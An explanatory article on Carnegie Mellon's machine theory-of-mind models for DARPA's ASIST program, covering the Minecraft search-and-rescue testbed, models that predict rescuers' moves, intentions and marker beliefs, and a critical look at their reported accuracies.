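# Carnegie Mellon's machine theory of mind research for DARPA's ASIST program

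## What did DARPA want, and what was Carnegie Mellon's part in it?

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) was a four-year program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted software that could watch a team at work, infer what each member believed and intended, and advise the team. Such software was called an ASI agent, short for artificial social intelligence, not artificial superintelligence. Katia Sycara's team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built one of the agents. The experiments took place in the video game Minecraft, where volunteers searched a damaged building for injured victims while the software tried to predict what they would do next.

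### Theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to infer what another person believes, wants and intends, and to use this to predict their actions. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, ran what became the classic test. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has kept track.

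Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both, pointing each time to where the marble really was. The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If she had seen the marble move, a child could have answered correctly by pointing to where it was, without thinking about Sally. Software can also give correct answers this way, which is why false beliefs matter so much in the ASIST experiments.

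To predict what someone will do, an observer needs to know what the person wants as well as what they believe. In the belief–desire–intention account, people form an intention (a plan to do something in particular) from their beliefs and desires, and then act on it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Presumably he wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway, or he may only have meant to return one. The walk looks the same in each case, so an observer can correctly predict where someone will go and still be wrong about why. A high score for predicting actions is therefore fairly weak evidence that a program has correctly inferred anyone's beliefs and desires.

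### Two earlier approaches

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's solution was to take a model of rational planning and run it backwards. In their experiment a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with three food trucks and two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People watching this conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which is not there at all. The model reaches the same conclusion by trying out many combinations of desires and starting beliefs and calculating how likely each would be to produce the walk it observed. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the calculation for a single action as:

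Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D the person's desires, P what they see, S the situation, and B their beliefs before (B₀) and after (B₁) looking. The last factor is the observer's prior guess. The other three cover what the person would see in that situation, how seeing it would change their beliefs, and how likely they would then be to act as they did. In the 2011 experiment, the model's output correlated at 0.90 with people's judgments of the student's desires and at 0.76 with their judgments of his beliefs. For a simpler version, which assumed that the student knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. The full model's results are good, but they come from a very small world. The model enumerates every possible arrangement of the trucks, which is easy with three trucks and two spots. If each of 26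 areas in a building may or may not hold a victim, there are already about 67 million arrangements.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, replaced the hand-written planner with ToMnet, a neural network that learned to model others from examples. One part of the network summarises an agent's character from its past behaviour, a second summarises its mental state from the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. The researchers trained ToMnet by meta-learning, giving it a long series of unfamiliar agents so that it got better at predicting a new one from a handful of observations. ToMnet passed a version of the Sally–Anne test in which objects sometimes swapped places outside an agent's field of view. But the agents were all computer programs moving around small grids (11 by 11 squares in the early experiments), and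 the researchers could generate as much of their behaviour as they liked. Recordings of people are much harder to get. Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, the Carnegie Mellon team's early paper on the rescue game, pointed out that nobody had yet applied this kind of network to human mental states.

### What ASIST asked for

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), on March 18, 2019. It asked for agents that would infer their human partners' goals and what those partners believed, "correctly or not", about their situation; predict what they would need; and then offer help suited to the moment. In a news release that week, *Using AI to Build Better Human-Machine Teams* (2019), the agency called AI's inability to model human partners the biggest single obstacle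 to effective human-machine teams.

The call divided the work among agent builders, social scientists who would develop and test hypotheses about teams, and one group that would build the testbed and run the evaluations. DARPA barred the evaluators from doing either of the other jobs, so that nobody would evaluate their own agent. By 2021 the program had six agent teams and six social-science teams, according to *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Aptima, the company Freeman worked for, shared the evaluation with Arizona State University.

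The original schedule ran for 48 months: 15 with a single human partner, 15 with several (DARPA spoke of teams of up to ten) and 18 with teams of specialists. Each phase was to have two evaluations. DARPA changed the schedule fairly early. Elliott and Sandberg (2021), in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, a slide deck by the program's manager and a technical adviser, say a successful first year allowed a faster move to teams. The agents' advice, however, seems to have come later than planned. Under the 2019 call, agents were to be giving a human partner useful information by the end of the first phase, but in Studies 1 and 2 they only watched, and Study 3 was to be the first in which they intervened.

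The slides also set out DARPA's targets for success. Agents should predict people's states and actions about as well as a human coach. Once agents started giving advice, more than 75 percent of users should use them and report trusting them, rising to more than 95 percent in the last phase. Teams with an agent should adapt to disruptions 30 percent faster than human teams, and later 60 percent faster.

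### Carnegie Mellon's project

Carnegie Mellon announced its award on February 5, 2020. *DARPA Project Aims To Use Machine Social Intelligence to Improve Teamwork* (Spice and Young, 2020) describes a four-year, $6.6 million project led by Sycara, a research professor at the university's Robotics Institute who had worked on software agents for decades. Her co-principal investigators were Changliu Liu, also of the Robotics Institute; Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh's School of Computing and Information; and Ryan McKendrick, a cognitive scientist at the defense company Northrop Grumman. Sycara wanted the software to detect whether a person was confused, inattentive or overloaded, and in some cases whether they were making mistakes because of wrong information or poor training.

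The team planned to infer one player's state of mind in the first year, then move on to several players in a changing environment. It expected to use meta-learning, the method behind ToMnet, but its published models of lone rescuers used other methods. Jain and colleagues compared two predictors, one built from hand-written rules and the other from neural networks trained on simulated players. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, built the belief–desire–intention framework into the structure of their model. Both papers acknowledge the same DARPA contract.

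Freeman and colleagues describe Carnegie Mellon's agent for the team evaluation as a modular neural network that infers each person's beliefs, goals and intentions, checks its predictions against what the person then does, and combines the individual models to reason about the team. It is the only one of the six agents they describe as a neural network. The other teams used methods such as probabilistic models, search over possible explanations and story understanding.

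### The rescue task

The testbed grew out of Malmo, Microsoft's open-source platform for AI experiments in Minecraft. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) lists five versions, from Sparky for the program's kickoff to Dragon for Study 4. In Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, one of the researchers says Minecraft was chosen partly because the pandemic ruled out in-person experiments. The pandemic can't fully explain the choice, since DARPA had suggested Minecraft as an example in 2019 and Carnegie Mellon's announcement already named it.

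The rules changed between studies, so numbers from different papers are not interchangeable. In the table, the "2020 version" is the one Jain and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues (2023) describe Study 1, and Oguntola and colleagues give the same victim counts, points and times for their data. The Study 2 column follows Freeman and colleagues.

| | 2020 version | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
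| Players per mission | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Participants | 8 | 57 | 192 (64 teams) |
| Time limit | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Building | 26 areas, 3 patterns of damage | 3 maps with different blockages | 2 layouts of victims and rubble |
| Victims | 20, of whom 5 critical | 34, of whom 10 critical | Regular and critical |
| Points | More for critical | 10 regular, 30 critical | 10 regular, 50 critical |
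| Time to treat | Longer for critical | 7.5 s regular, 15 s critical | 7.5 s regular, 15 s critical |

In the single-player game, a rescuer walks through the building and treats victims, which the researchers call triage. Players in the 2020 version received the original floor plan, which no longer quite matched the building because walls had collapsed, holes had opened and fires blocked the way. In Study 1, critical victims died after five minutes. Treating one earned two points per second, compared with 1.3 for a regular victim, so players who knew the rules had good reason to look for critical victims first. Treating all 34 victims would take five and a half of the ten minutes, leaving little time to search.

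The experimenters deliberately varied how much players knew about the rules. The word "beep" appeared in the chat window outside a room with only regular victims, and "beep beep" appeared outside a room with at least one critical victim. The experimenters told one third of the players what these signals meant and how the two types of victim differed in points and treatment time. They told another third only about the points and times, and the rest about neither. They had no group that knew only the signals, because knowing which type of victim is in a room gives a player no reason to prefer one type without also knowing what each is worth.

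These knowledge conditions gave the researchers something they rarely have, a record of what each player knew. If an agent saw a player ignore a "beep beep" and inferred that nobody had told them what it meant, the researchers could check whether the agent was right. But the condition only records what the experimenters said at the start, which may not match what the player believed eight minutes later. The signal and the points worked the same way for everyone, and the score was on the screen, so an observant player could have worked out the rules during the mission.

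Study 2 made the players depend on one another. Each could act as a medic, who treated victims; a searcher, who found and moved them; or an engineer, who cleared rubble. All three players had to gather around a critical victim to wake them before the medic could start treatment. Some rooms had a hidden plate that froze any player who stepped on it until a medic came. Each player also had a partial map that showed the victims and rubble in two sections, one visible to everybody and one visible only to that player. No map showed the victims and rubble in the other sections. The agents had to infer which player had which map, but later analyses suggested that players often ignored the maps, in which case their behaviour would reveal little about which one they had.

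Corral, Tatapudi and colleagues (2021) write in *Building a Synthetic Task Environment to Support Artificial Social Intelligence Research* that they designed the environment to give agents ample opportunities to demonstrate a theory of mind. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that opportunities are not enough, because the ASIST agents could handle their interactions with people, perhaps even optimally, without reasoning about minds. This seems right for much of the game. If a rescuer is standing in front of a critical victim, one can guess what the rescuer will do next without knowing anything about their beliefs.

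In Study 2, a variant of the Sally–Anne test best answers the objection. Players used numbered marker blocks to tell teammates what a room contained. For two of the three players, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here". The experimenters secretly reversed these meanings in the third player's legend. If a teammate found a regular victim and left a 2 at the door, the third player would take it to mean there was no victim and might well walk past. Each time this player came upon a teammate's marker, the agent had to predict whether they would go in. An agent that considered only what was really in the room would tend to get it wrong. However, players could talk to each other and might discover the mix-up, and a rescuer may enter a room for reasons unrelated to the marker.

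## How well could the models predict a lone rescuer's next move?

Carnegie Mellon's first models correctly predicted the next area a lone rescuer would enter about two-thirds of the time, somewhat better than people who watched recordings of the same missions. One of the models also predicted whether the rescuer was putting critical victims first with 98.8 percent accuracy, but there are good reasons to be cautious about that figure.

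Both results come from Jain and colleagues. One task was to predict which of the building's 26 areas (rooms, corridors and elevators) the rescuer would enter next. The other was to identify the rescuer's triage strategy, either "selective" (critical victims first) or "opportunistic" (whichever victim comes first).

### Rules written by hand

The first method was evidence accumulation. The program keeps a belief vector, a list with one probability for each possible answer. If there are d possible answers, every entry starts at 1/d. The researchers wrote a library of events that count as evidence and paired each event with a function that changes the belief vector. The program steps through a recording, and when it finds one of these events at time t it applies the matching function:

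bₜ₊₁ = fₜ(bₜ)

It then picks the answer with the highest probability.

The library has two triage strategies, "selective" and "opportunistic". Ignoring a regular victim makes "selective" more likely, and treating one on sight makes "opportunistic" more likely. Jain and colleagues don't give the size of these updates, so suppose, for illustration, that each event doubles the weight of the strategy it favours and the program then rescales the two weights to add up to 1. Both strategies start at 0.5. If the rescuer walks past a regular victim, "selective" rises to 0.67, and after a second it reaches 0.80. If the rescuer then stops to treat a third, "selective" falls back to 0.67, so the program still outputs "selective".

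To predict which area the rescuer will enter next, the program uses a graph of which areas of the damaged building connect. Its rules raise the probability of each connected area based on how far away it is and how many connections it has. They lower the probability of areas the rescuer has already visited, because someone searching for victims has little reason to go back.

Jain and colleagues intended this method as an upper bound on what a neural network could achieve, since the rules contained all the background knowledge they had. A network could still outperform it by learning a habit that nobody had written into the rules.

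### Neural networks trained on simulated players

In the second method, neural networks learned what counts as evidence. For triage strategy, the researchers used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Each item contained the time, the rescuer's coordinates and the condition of the victim in view. Victims come into view at irregular intervals, which an ordinary LSTM doesn't handle, so the researchers tried three ways of accounting for time. Time2Vec, a learned representation of time, was the most accurate at 70.7 percent. Updating the summary with a learned differential equation gave 67.4 percent, and letting it decay between events gave 63.0 percent.

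To predict the next area, the researchers used a small transformer, a network that weighs all the earlier items in a sequence against one another. They gave it the list of areas the rescuer had visited so far but not the map, so it had to learn which areas connect from the order in which rescuers visited them.

Eight players can't supply enough recordings to train networks like these, so the researchers wrote programs that play the game, called "faux humans". They trained the networks on the programs' missions, then tested the networks on real people. The faux humans followed rules for particular strategies and moved around a flat grid version of the building, according to *Learning Mental Models of Experts in a Simulated Search and Rescue* (Jena, 2021), a master's thesis by one of the researchers.

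A program that searches efficiently doesn't behave much like a person, so the team collected a few pilot missions and copied some of the biases it saw into its faux humans. People usually chose a good next goal but not always the best one. The researchers modelled this with a Boltzmann distribution, which in its usual form makes the probability of choosing goal g proportional to exp(V(g)/T), where V(g) is the goal's value and T sets how random the choice is. People also planned by room instead of by individual step, and they searched greedily nearby while following a longer plan to visit one cluster of rooms after another. None of these biases makes a faux human forget which rooms it has searched, which is an important omission because forgetting was common among the real players.

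### The comparison with human observers

The eight players completed 24 missions, of which 18 had usable recordings. Jain and colleagues then recruited 50 human observers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each observer watched one mission in 30 clips, which showed the rescuer's screen and a map of the building. Each clip stopped at a decision point, and the observer chose a prediction from a menu. The next clip began with what the rescuer actually did.

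| | Triage strategy | Next location |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Evidence accumulation | 98.8% | 68.5% |
| Neural model | 70.7% | 67.0% |

A year later, Li, Zheng and colleagues reported the observers' accuracy on other questions in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*. The observers were right 56.0 percent of the time about whether a rescuer would treat the victim in view, and 31.2 percent about whether a rescuer would enter the door in view. They were right 74.0 percent of the time about whether a player knew about the two types of victim, but did no better than a coin flip (46.2 percent) on whether a player knew what the beeps meant.

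The observers' 31.2 percent accuracy on doors is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. One likely reason is that the researchers counted every door that came into view as a decision point. A mission had around 300 decision points of all kinds in roughly ten minutes, or one every two seconds, and a rescuer can't enter most of the doors they see at that rate. If the observers took each pause in the video as a hint that something was about to happen, they would have answered "yes" far too often.

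Li and colleagues put more weight on false beliefs. A rescuer who has forgotten searching a room may go back in, and an observer who remembers the first visit won't expect it. Their evidence comes from the players, who had to think aloud during the missions while two raters sorted their remarks into 27 categories. Remarks that might contain a false belief, such as those about where the player was or which rooms they had searched, made up 17.0 percent of the total in the first half of a mission and 34.8 percent in the second. One player who had already searched every room said, "I don't remember if there were any in 207." The observers' accuracy on doors and victims also fell slightly as missions went on, even though they had seen more of the player.

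This is suggestive, but the raters counted remarks on topics where false beliefs are likely and did not check each remark against the facts. Players also have more search history to talk about as a mission goes on. The two raters agreed on only 64.4 percent of the codes in the one mission they both coded. Still, if rescuers do forget more as a mission goes on, the hand-written rule that people avoid rooms they have visited should become less reliable towards the end, when a rescuer may most need help.

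### Did the models beat people?

Jain and colleagues concluded that their models outperformed humans on both tasks. The claim is fairly believable for the next location, because those predictions can be checked against the game log. However, the models and the human observers were tested differently. The observers judged ten sampled decision points of each type per mission, while the models covered all the relevant ones. The observers also predicted the next location when a rescuer finished treating a victim or left a room, whereas the transformer predicted it each time a rescuer entered a new area.

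That difference could matter a good deal because some moves are much easier to predict than others. Jena describes the task as a choice among 26 areas, but a rescuer can only walk into an area that connects to the current one. In an example route of 38 areas from Jain and colleagues, the player visits two bathrooms and an elevator and returns straight to the lobby each time. A model that had learned only where the doors are would predict such returns correctly. If the models' test contained more of these moves than the observers' test, some of the models' lead of about ten points came from easier moves rather than a better understanding of rescuers.

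The triage result has a bigger problem, because the observers' and models' scores may not be comparable. Jain and colleagues call triage strategy a two-way choice, but Li and colleagues list it as a three-way choice for the observers and report the same 65.5 percent. They also mention that some players mixed the two strategies, which may have been the third option. If the observers had three options and the models had two, guessing would have given the observers 33 percent and the models 50.

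It's also unclear where the correct answers came from. The game log doesn't record a player's strategy, so somebody had to label it. Jena writes that the team sorted behaviour into a few distinct groups and found that players deviated little from them, but doesn't explain who labelled the human missions or by what rule. The obvious rule would be to check whether the player skipped or treated regular victims, and those are the two events in the evidence library. The program also gives its answer for each moment after taking in that moment's evidence. If the labels came from the same acts, the program was largely reproducing the labelling.

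The score itself makes it more likely that the players' strategies weren't established independently, for example by asking them. An accuracy of 98.8 percent means about one mistake in 83 answers, and the program would probably have made more if its answers had been checked against independent ones. It has to guess until the first piece of evidence arrives, and because it adds up evidence, it should be slow to notice when a player changes strategy. Jena says that players did change strategy mid-mission, for instance after seeing critical victims die.

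The neural model's 70.7 percent looks less suspicious but is hard to interpret without knowing how often each strategy occurred. If two thirds of the correct answers were "selective", a program that always gave that answer would score 67 percent. Jain and colleagues give no baseline of this kind. *Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior* (Basavaraj, Pyarelal and Carter, 2022) shows how much one can matter. Basavaraj and colleagues predicted the next 30 seconds of behaviour for players in ASIST's third study, choosing among 11 types of action. Random guessing would be right about 9 percent of the time, but always answering "navigating the corridor" was right 53 percent of the time. Their two LSTMs scored 67 and 71 percent, which is a real improvement on 53 percent but a much smaller one than the improvement over random guessing.

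A better test is to predict something that the log records. *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2022), a University of Arizona study also funded by ASIST, used a network to predict which type of victim a lone rescuer would treat next. The network combined the rescuer's last six steps with a record of the areas visited and the victims left in each. In one example, a rescuer had treated the critical victim in a room and left two regular ones. In the next room, the network gave a probability of about 0.9 that the next victim treated would be critical. It also made the exit the most likely destination, although regular victims were closer, and the rescuer did leave. Adding the longer record of the rescuer's choices significantly improved accuracy over using recent steps alone.

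### Moving to a new building

*Transfer Learning for Human Navigation and Triage Strategies Prediction* (Guo, Jena and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network trained on one map could be adapted to another. A model that needs new recordings for every building wouldn't be much use after an earthquake. The team used a small map called Sparky and another called Falcon, which Jena describes as at least four times as large. They had 8 recordings of people on Sparky and 171 on Falcon, and set aside 33 of the Falcon recordings for testing.

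The method first turns the building into a graph. Each room, stretch of hallway or intersection is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if a person can walk between them. Rubble removes an edge and a hole in a wall adds one. The researchers then group the rooms that open onto the same stretch of hallway into what they call a clique, and merge cliques that share a room. They expected rescuers to finish one clique before starting the next.

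The network also needs to know where the rescuer has been. Each time the rescuer enters a new area, the program gives every visited area i the value

fₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = γ^(t − tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the last time step at which the rescuer was there and γ is a number below 1. The current area has the value 1, and the others fade as the rescuer moves on. With γ = 0.9, for example, an area the rescuer left three steps ago would have the value 0.73. This is more flexible than the earlier rule, which treated any visited room as one to avoid. A network that can see how long ago each visit was could in principle learn that people return to rooms they searched a long time ago.

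These values go into a recurrent graph network, of a type that other researchers had used to forecast traffic in one city with data from another. It spreads the visit history F through the building by computing

Σ (W_O (D_O⁻¹A)ᵈ + W_I (D_I⁻¹A)ᵈ) F, for d = 0 to K − 1

The matrix A records which areas connect. Dividing A by the number of connections (the D matrices) gives the chances of moving from each area to its neighbours, and raising the result to the power d covers journeys of d steps. The network learns the weights W_O and W_I, which represent where people tend to go next and where they tend to come from. The recurrent part then forecasts the next visit values, and the area with the highest value is the predicted destination.

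Guo and colleagues trained the network on Sparky and then gave it between one and ten Falcon recordings for each version of the map. It beat hand-written rules and a standard statistical method for forecasting time series. A network trained on the Falcon recordings alone reached about the same accuracy, but more slowly. The benefit of pre-training was therefore rather small, since the team was short of recordings, not computer time. Pre-training on the same building with different damage helped no more than pre-training on a different building, which suggests that blocked corridors and new holes change people's routes about as much as a new floor plan does.

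The hand-written rules in this comparison accounted for each player's knowledge condition and were generally more accurate for players who knew what the beeps meant.

For triage, the researchers moved from a game with two types of victim to one with three, and defined four strategies. A "strict" rescuer treats only the most urgent type until those victims have died or been saved, a "slack" one treats both urgent types as they turn up, a "preemptive" one treats everybody, and a "probabilistic" one compares the number of victims still waiting with the number there is time to treat. Pre-training helped more here. A network pre-trained on the game with two types needed about 30 recordings of the new game to match one trained from scratch on all of them, and did better with more.

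However, rule-based programs, not people, produced all the recordings in the triage experiment, 100 for each strategy, including the ones for testing. This solves the labelling problem, because the researchers knew which strategy each program was following. But the network only had to recognise which of a few programs had produced a recording, and these programs never switched strategy or lost track of a victim. The result is evidence that this kind of network can adapt to new rules from a few examples, but this hasn't been tested with human players.

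### Better simulated players

This line of work depended on how closely the faux humans resembled people. Jena tried to replace hand-written rules with imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. His method combined direct copying with training against a second network that learns to distinguish the copied behaviour from the original. It learned up to ten times faster than training against the second network alone. He tested it on standard control problems, small grid worlds and a car-racing game, but not on the rescue recordings.

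*Coordinating Heterogeneous Teams for Urban Search and Rescue* (Zhao, 2022), a thesis funded by the same DARPA award, gives the best evidence that synthetic missions can help with predictions about real people. By then the program had moved on to teams of three. Zhao wrote planning programs that could request help from one another, adjusted them to resemble the players in 12 pilot missions, and ran them for 3,000 missions. He then trained a transformer to forecast a team's score one minute ahead or at the end of the mission.

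Zhao first compared a forecaster trained only on the 12 human missions with one trained only on the 3,000 synthetic ones, and tested both on 32 new human missions. He then trained forecasters on those 32 missions, with and without the synthetic ones, and tested them on 184 missions in which the teams received advice. The synthetic data reduced the error in every case, by up to half. It helped most with forecasts of the final score, where the forecaster trained on the 12 human missions soon began to memorise them. For forecasts one minute ahead, the main benefit was more stable training.

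Twelve missions are very little data for a transformer, so the first comparison was easy to win. The second is more convincing because adding synthetic data to human data helped, and the test teams played under different conditions. But a team's score is a much coarser target than a rescuer's next move. A model can predict the score well from the number of victims saved and the time left, without representing what any player believes or intends.

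## How did the models infer intentions and beliefs?

Carnegie Mellon's model for lone rescuers correctly inferred where a player was heading 84.0 percent of the time, but it used a fixed rule to work out what the player believed. A later model for teams did infer a belief, which marker legend each player was using, with 70.5 percent accuracy. Both results come from very small test sets.

### From belief to action

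Oguntola and colleagues divided their model of a lone rescuer into three parts, following the belief–desire–intention account. A belief model tracks what the player thinks is in the building. A desire model takes those beliefs and outputs an intention, which here is a victim, a door or a hole in a wall that the player is trying to reach. An action model then predicts the player's next step towards it, such as turning left or opening a door. The researchers used a neural network for the desire model and hand-written rules for the other two. If they had trained three networks together, the numbers passed between them would not necessarily have represented beliefs or intentions.

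The belief model treats the building as a flat grid. For each square it keeps a probability for every type of block that might be there. When the player sees a square, the type they see gets a probability of 1. After each time step, about half a second, every probability b fades a little:

b → (b + ε) / (1 + Kε)

K is the number of block types, and ε, which the researchers set to 0.01, controls how fast the player forgets. Each step divides the gap between b and 1/K by 1 + Kε, so the probabilities in the grid drift back towards being equal for every type. With ten types, the probability that a victim is where the player last saw it drops from 1 to 0.23 after ten seconds. After a minute it is almost exactly 0.1, the same as for a square the player has never seen.

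Real players forgot things too, but surely not this fast. The grid also starts out uniform, although the players had received the original floor plan. Oguntola and colleagues didn't compare the grid with what players believed, so it is best read as a rough record of what a player has seen in the last few seconds. The program knew exactly what was on the player's screen, but a robot working beside someone has to guess what that person sees. Kolb, Garg and colleagues are still working on how to estimate a person's beliefs from what the robot observes, in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026).

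The desire model uses an architecture that other researchers developed for dividing images into regions. It compresses the belief grid into a summary, then expands it into a new grid showing how likely each square is to be the player's destination. The action model is A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points.

### Getting labels for intentions

To train the desire model, the researchers needed examples of beliefs paired with intentions. The game logs show actions, such as a right turn, but not where the player meant to go. Training the network on the actions alone doesn't work either. A neural network learns by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change its error. A* prevents this calculation when it converts a destination into the next action, because a tiny change in the destination usually leaves the action the same and occasionally flips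 it from left to right.

Oguntola and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the inverse action model, to work backwards from an action to the intention behind it. It approximates Bayes' rule:

p(z | b, a) ∝ p(a | b, z) · p(z | b)

Here z is the player's intention, b is their beliefs and a is their action. The prior, p(z | b), weights each place where the player might believe there is a victim or a door by the inverse of its distance. A* search is used to calculate p(a | b, z), the probability of the action given the player's beliefs and intention.

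Suppose a player is in a corridor with one door two squares to the left, another door four squares to the right and a victim eight squares to the right. The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which normalize to 57, 29 and 14 percent. The player then turns right. An A* path to the left-hand door would never start by turning right, so the model rules that door out, leaving the other door at 67 percent and the victim at 33 percent.

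The researchers trained the network to infer intentions using synthetic examples. To make them, they ran recordings of players through the belief model, sampled many possible destinations for each moment from the prior, and used A* to find the action each would lead to. Because they had chosen the destinations, they knew the intention behind every action. They then gave the trained network real players' actions and used the intentions it inferred as labels for the desire model. They also used the victim or door a player reached next as a label when the recording showed it.

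Like Bayesian theory of mind, the method works backwards from players' actions to the plans behind them, but a network learns the answers in advance, so the program doesn't have to compare every possibility each time. The method assumes that players take the shortest route, so someone who stops to look around or is lost will produce misleading labels, though the places they eventually reach should correct some of them.

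### Concept whitening

Oguntola and colleagues also wanted the model to give reasons for its predictions. A neural network's internal summary is a list of numbers, and each number usually mixes together many things. Concept whitening, a technique from image recognition, reorganises the list so that some of the numbers each track one named concept. It first rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, which is the "whitening". It then rotates the axes so that the first number is high when the first concept applies, the second number when the second concept applies, and so on. For a summary z:

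ẑ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

where μ is the average summary, W does the whitening and Q is the rotation. Training chooses Q to maximise

Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ ẑⱼ(b), for b in Bⱼ

where Bⱼ is a set of nⱼ belief grids from moments when concept j applied. In other words, each number should be as high as possible, on average, for examples of its own concept. The researchers alternated between training the network to predict intentions and adjusting Q.

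The researchers chose ten concepts. Three described what was in view (a door or opening, a regular victim, a critical victim), four described how much of the mission had passed, and three described what the experimenters had told the player about points and beeps (the knowledge conditions). The researchers used data from 75 recorded missions and held out 15 for testing. They trained some networks from scratch and started others from the weights of the network without concepts.

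| Concepts | From scratch | From the network without concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| View (3) | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| View and time (7) | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| View, time and knowledge (10) | 84.0% | 84.1% |

The full set of concepts improved accuracy by 11 points, which is encouraging because a more interpretable network might be expected to be less accurate. But a poor set, containing only the three concepts about what was in view, lowered accuracy by 32 points compared with using none.

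It's harder to explain why the knowledge concepts helped so much. The network's input is the belief grid, which doesn't include what the experimenters told the player. The network would have to infer this from traces in a grid that fades within seconds. Perhaps the labels helped it find such traces, or perhaps the extra structure just improved training.

Fifteen missions, about five for each knowledge condition, are too few to tell, and predictions from the same mission aren't independent because one player's habits affect all of them. Oguntola and colleagues don't report a range of results from repeated training runs or different test sets. The 75 missions also outnumber the 57 participants in Study 1, so some players probably contributed more than one. If a player appeared in both the training and test data, the network may have predicted better because it had learned that player's habits.

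The 84 percent also isn't comparable with the two-thirds accuracy of the 2020 models that predicted a rescuer's next area. Oguntola and colleagues' model made a new prediction every half second while the player was on the way somewhere, and the researchers scored the most common prediction. The last predictions might come when the player was a step away from the door.

### From an inference to advice

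The concepts were mainly meant to help an agent decide what advice to give. In Oguntola and colleagues' example, a player hears a beep and the model predicts that they will walk past the door. If the most important concept behind the prediction is that the player doesn't know what the beep means, the agent should explain it. If the most important concept is that more than eight minutes have passed, the player may be short of time, and explaining the beep would be a distraction.

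Some evidence suggests that the concepts are meaningful. When the model predicted that a player was heading for a critical victim, the concepts for times after five minutes, when the critical victims are dead, had no activation on average. A decision tree given only the concept activations correctly identified whether the model had predicted a regular victim, a critical victim or an opening 93.0 percent of the time. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the concepts describe what is in view and players often head for what is in front of them.

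A more useful test for the beep example would check whether the activations identify the players who hadn't been told what the beeps meant. The experimenters had records of who had been told, but Oguntola and colleagues don't report such a test. This may be hard to infer, since human observers in Li and colleagues' study did no better than chance. The belief grid also contains only blocks, so the model would need another input to register the beep.

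### Inferring beliefs in a team

In *Sequential Theory of Mind Modeling in Team Search and Rescue Tasks* (2021), Li, Le and colleagues modelled teams of three in which one player had a different marker legend from the other two. Two players had legend A, in which 1 meant no victim, 2 a regular victim and 3 a critical victim. The third had legend B, which swapped the meanings of 1 and 2. The model had to infer which legend each player was using, which could change during a mission if the team discovered the mix-up and agreed on a common legend.

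Li and colleagues assumed that players would change legends only after the team had talked about markers. To find these conversations, they used BERT, a language model already trained on a large collection of text, and trained it further to classify whether each transcribed remark was about markers. Only 67 of the 2,725 remarks in the training data were about markers, so the researchers added extra copies of them. On nine new teams, 81.0 percent of the remarks the classifier flagged were about markers.

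This measure, called precision, ignores remarks that the classifier missed. Li and colleagues chose it because they cared more about flagging relevant remarks than about finding every one. But the misses probably matter more, because a false alarm only cuts a stretch of play in two, while a missed conversation could be the one in which the players switched legends. The model would then treat their beliefs as constant when they had changed.

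The flagged remarks divide each mission into intervals. For each interval, the program counts how often a player sees something and soon afterwards does something related to it. There are 12 counts, one for each pairing of a marker number (1, 2 or 3) with a possible meaning (no victim, regular victim, critical victim or rubble). The count for "2 means regular victim" goes up by one if a player sees a regular victim and then places a 2, or sees a 2 and then rescues a regular victim. A gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, takes the counts for each interval in turn and outputs legend A, legend B or "other".

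Suppose Green has legend B and Red has legend A. Red finds an empty room and leaves a 1 at the door. Green thinks this means there is a regular victim inside, goes in, finds nobody and leaves. The program records that Green saw a 1 and didn't rescue anyone, so it adds one to its count for "1 means no victim", which wrongly suggests that Green has legend A. In the next room, Green finds a regular victim and places a 1. The program adds one to its count for "1 means regular victim", which correctly suggests legend B.

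A marker Green places reflects Green's own legend, but a rescue Green makes after seeing Red's marker depends largely on what is in the room, and therefore on Red's legend. The program counts both kinds of evidence together and doesn't record who placed the marker, so the network can't learn to give Green's own markers more weight. Green's decision to enter the room would be better evidence, but it isn't one of the listed actions.

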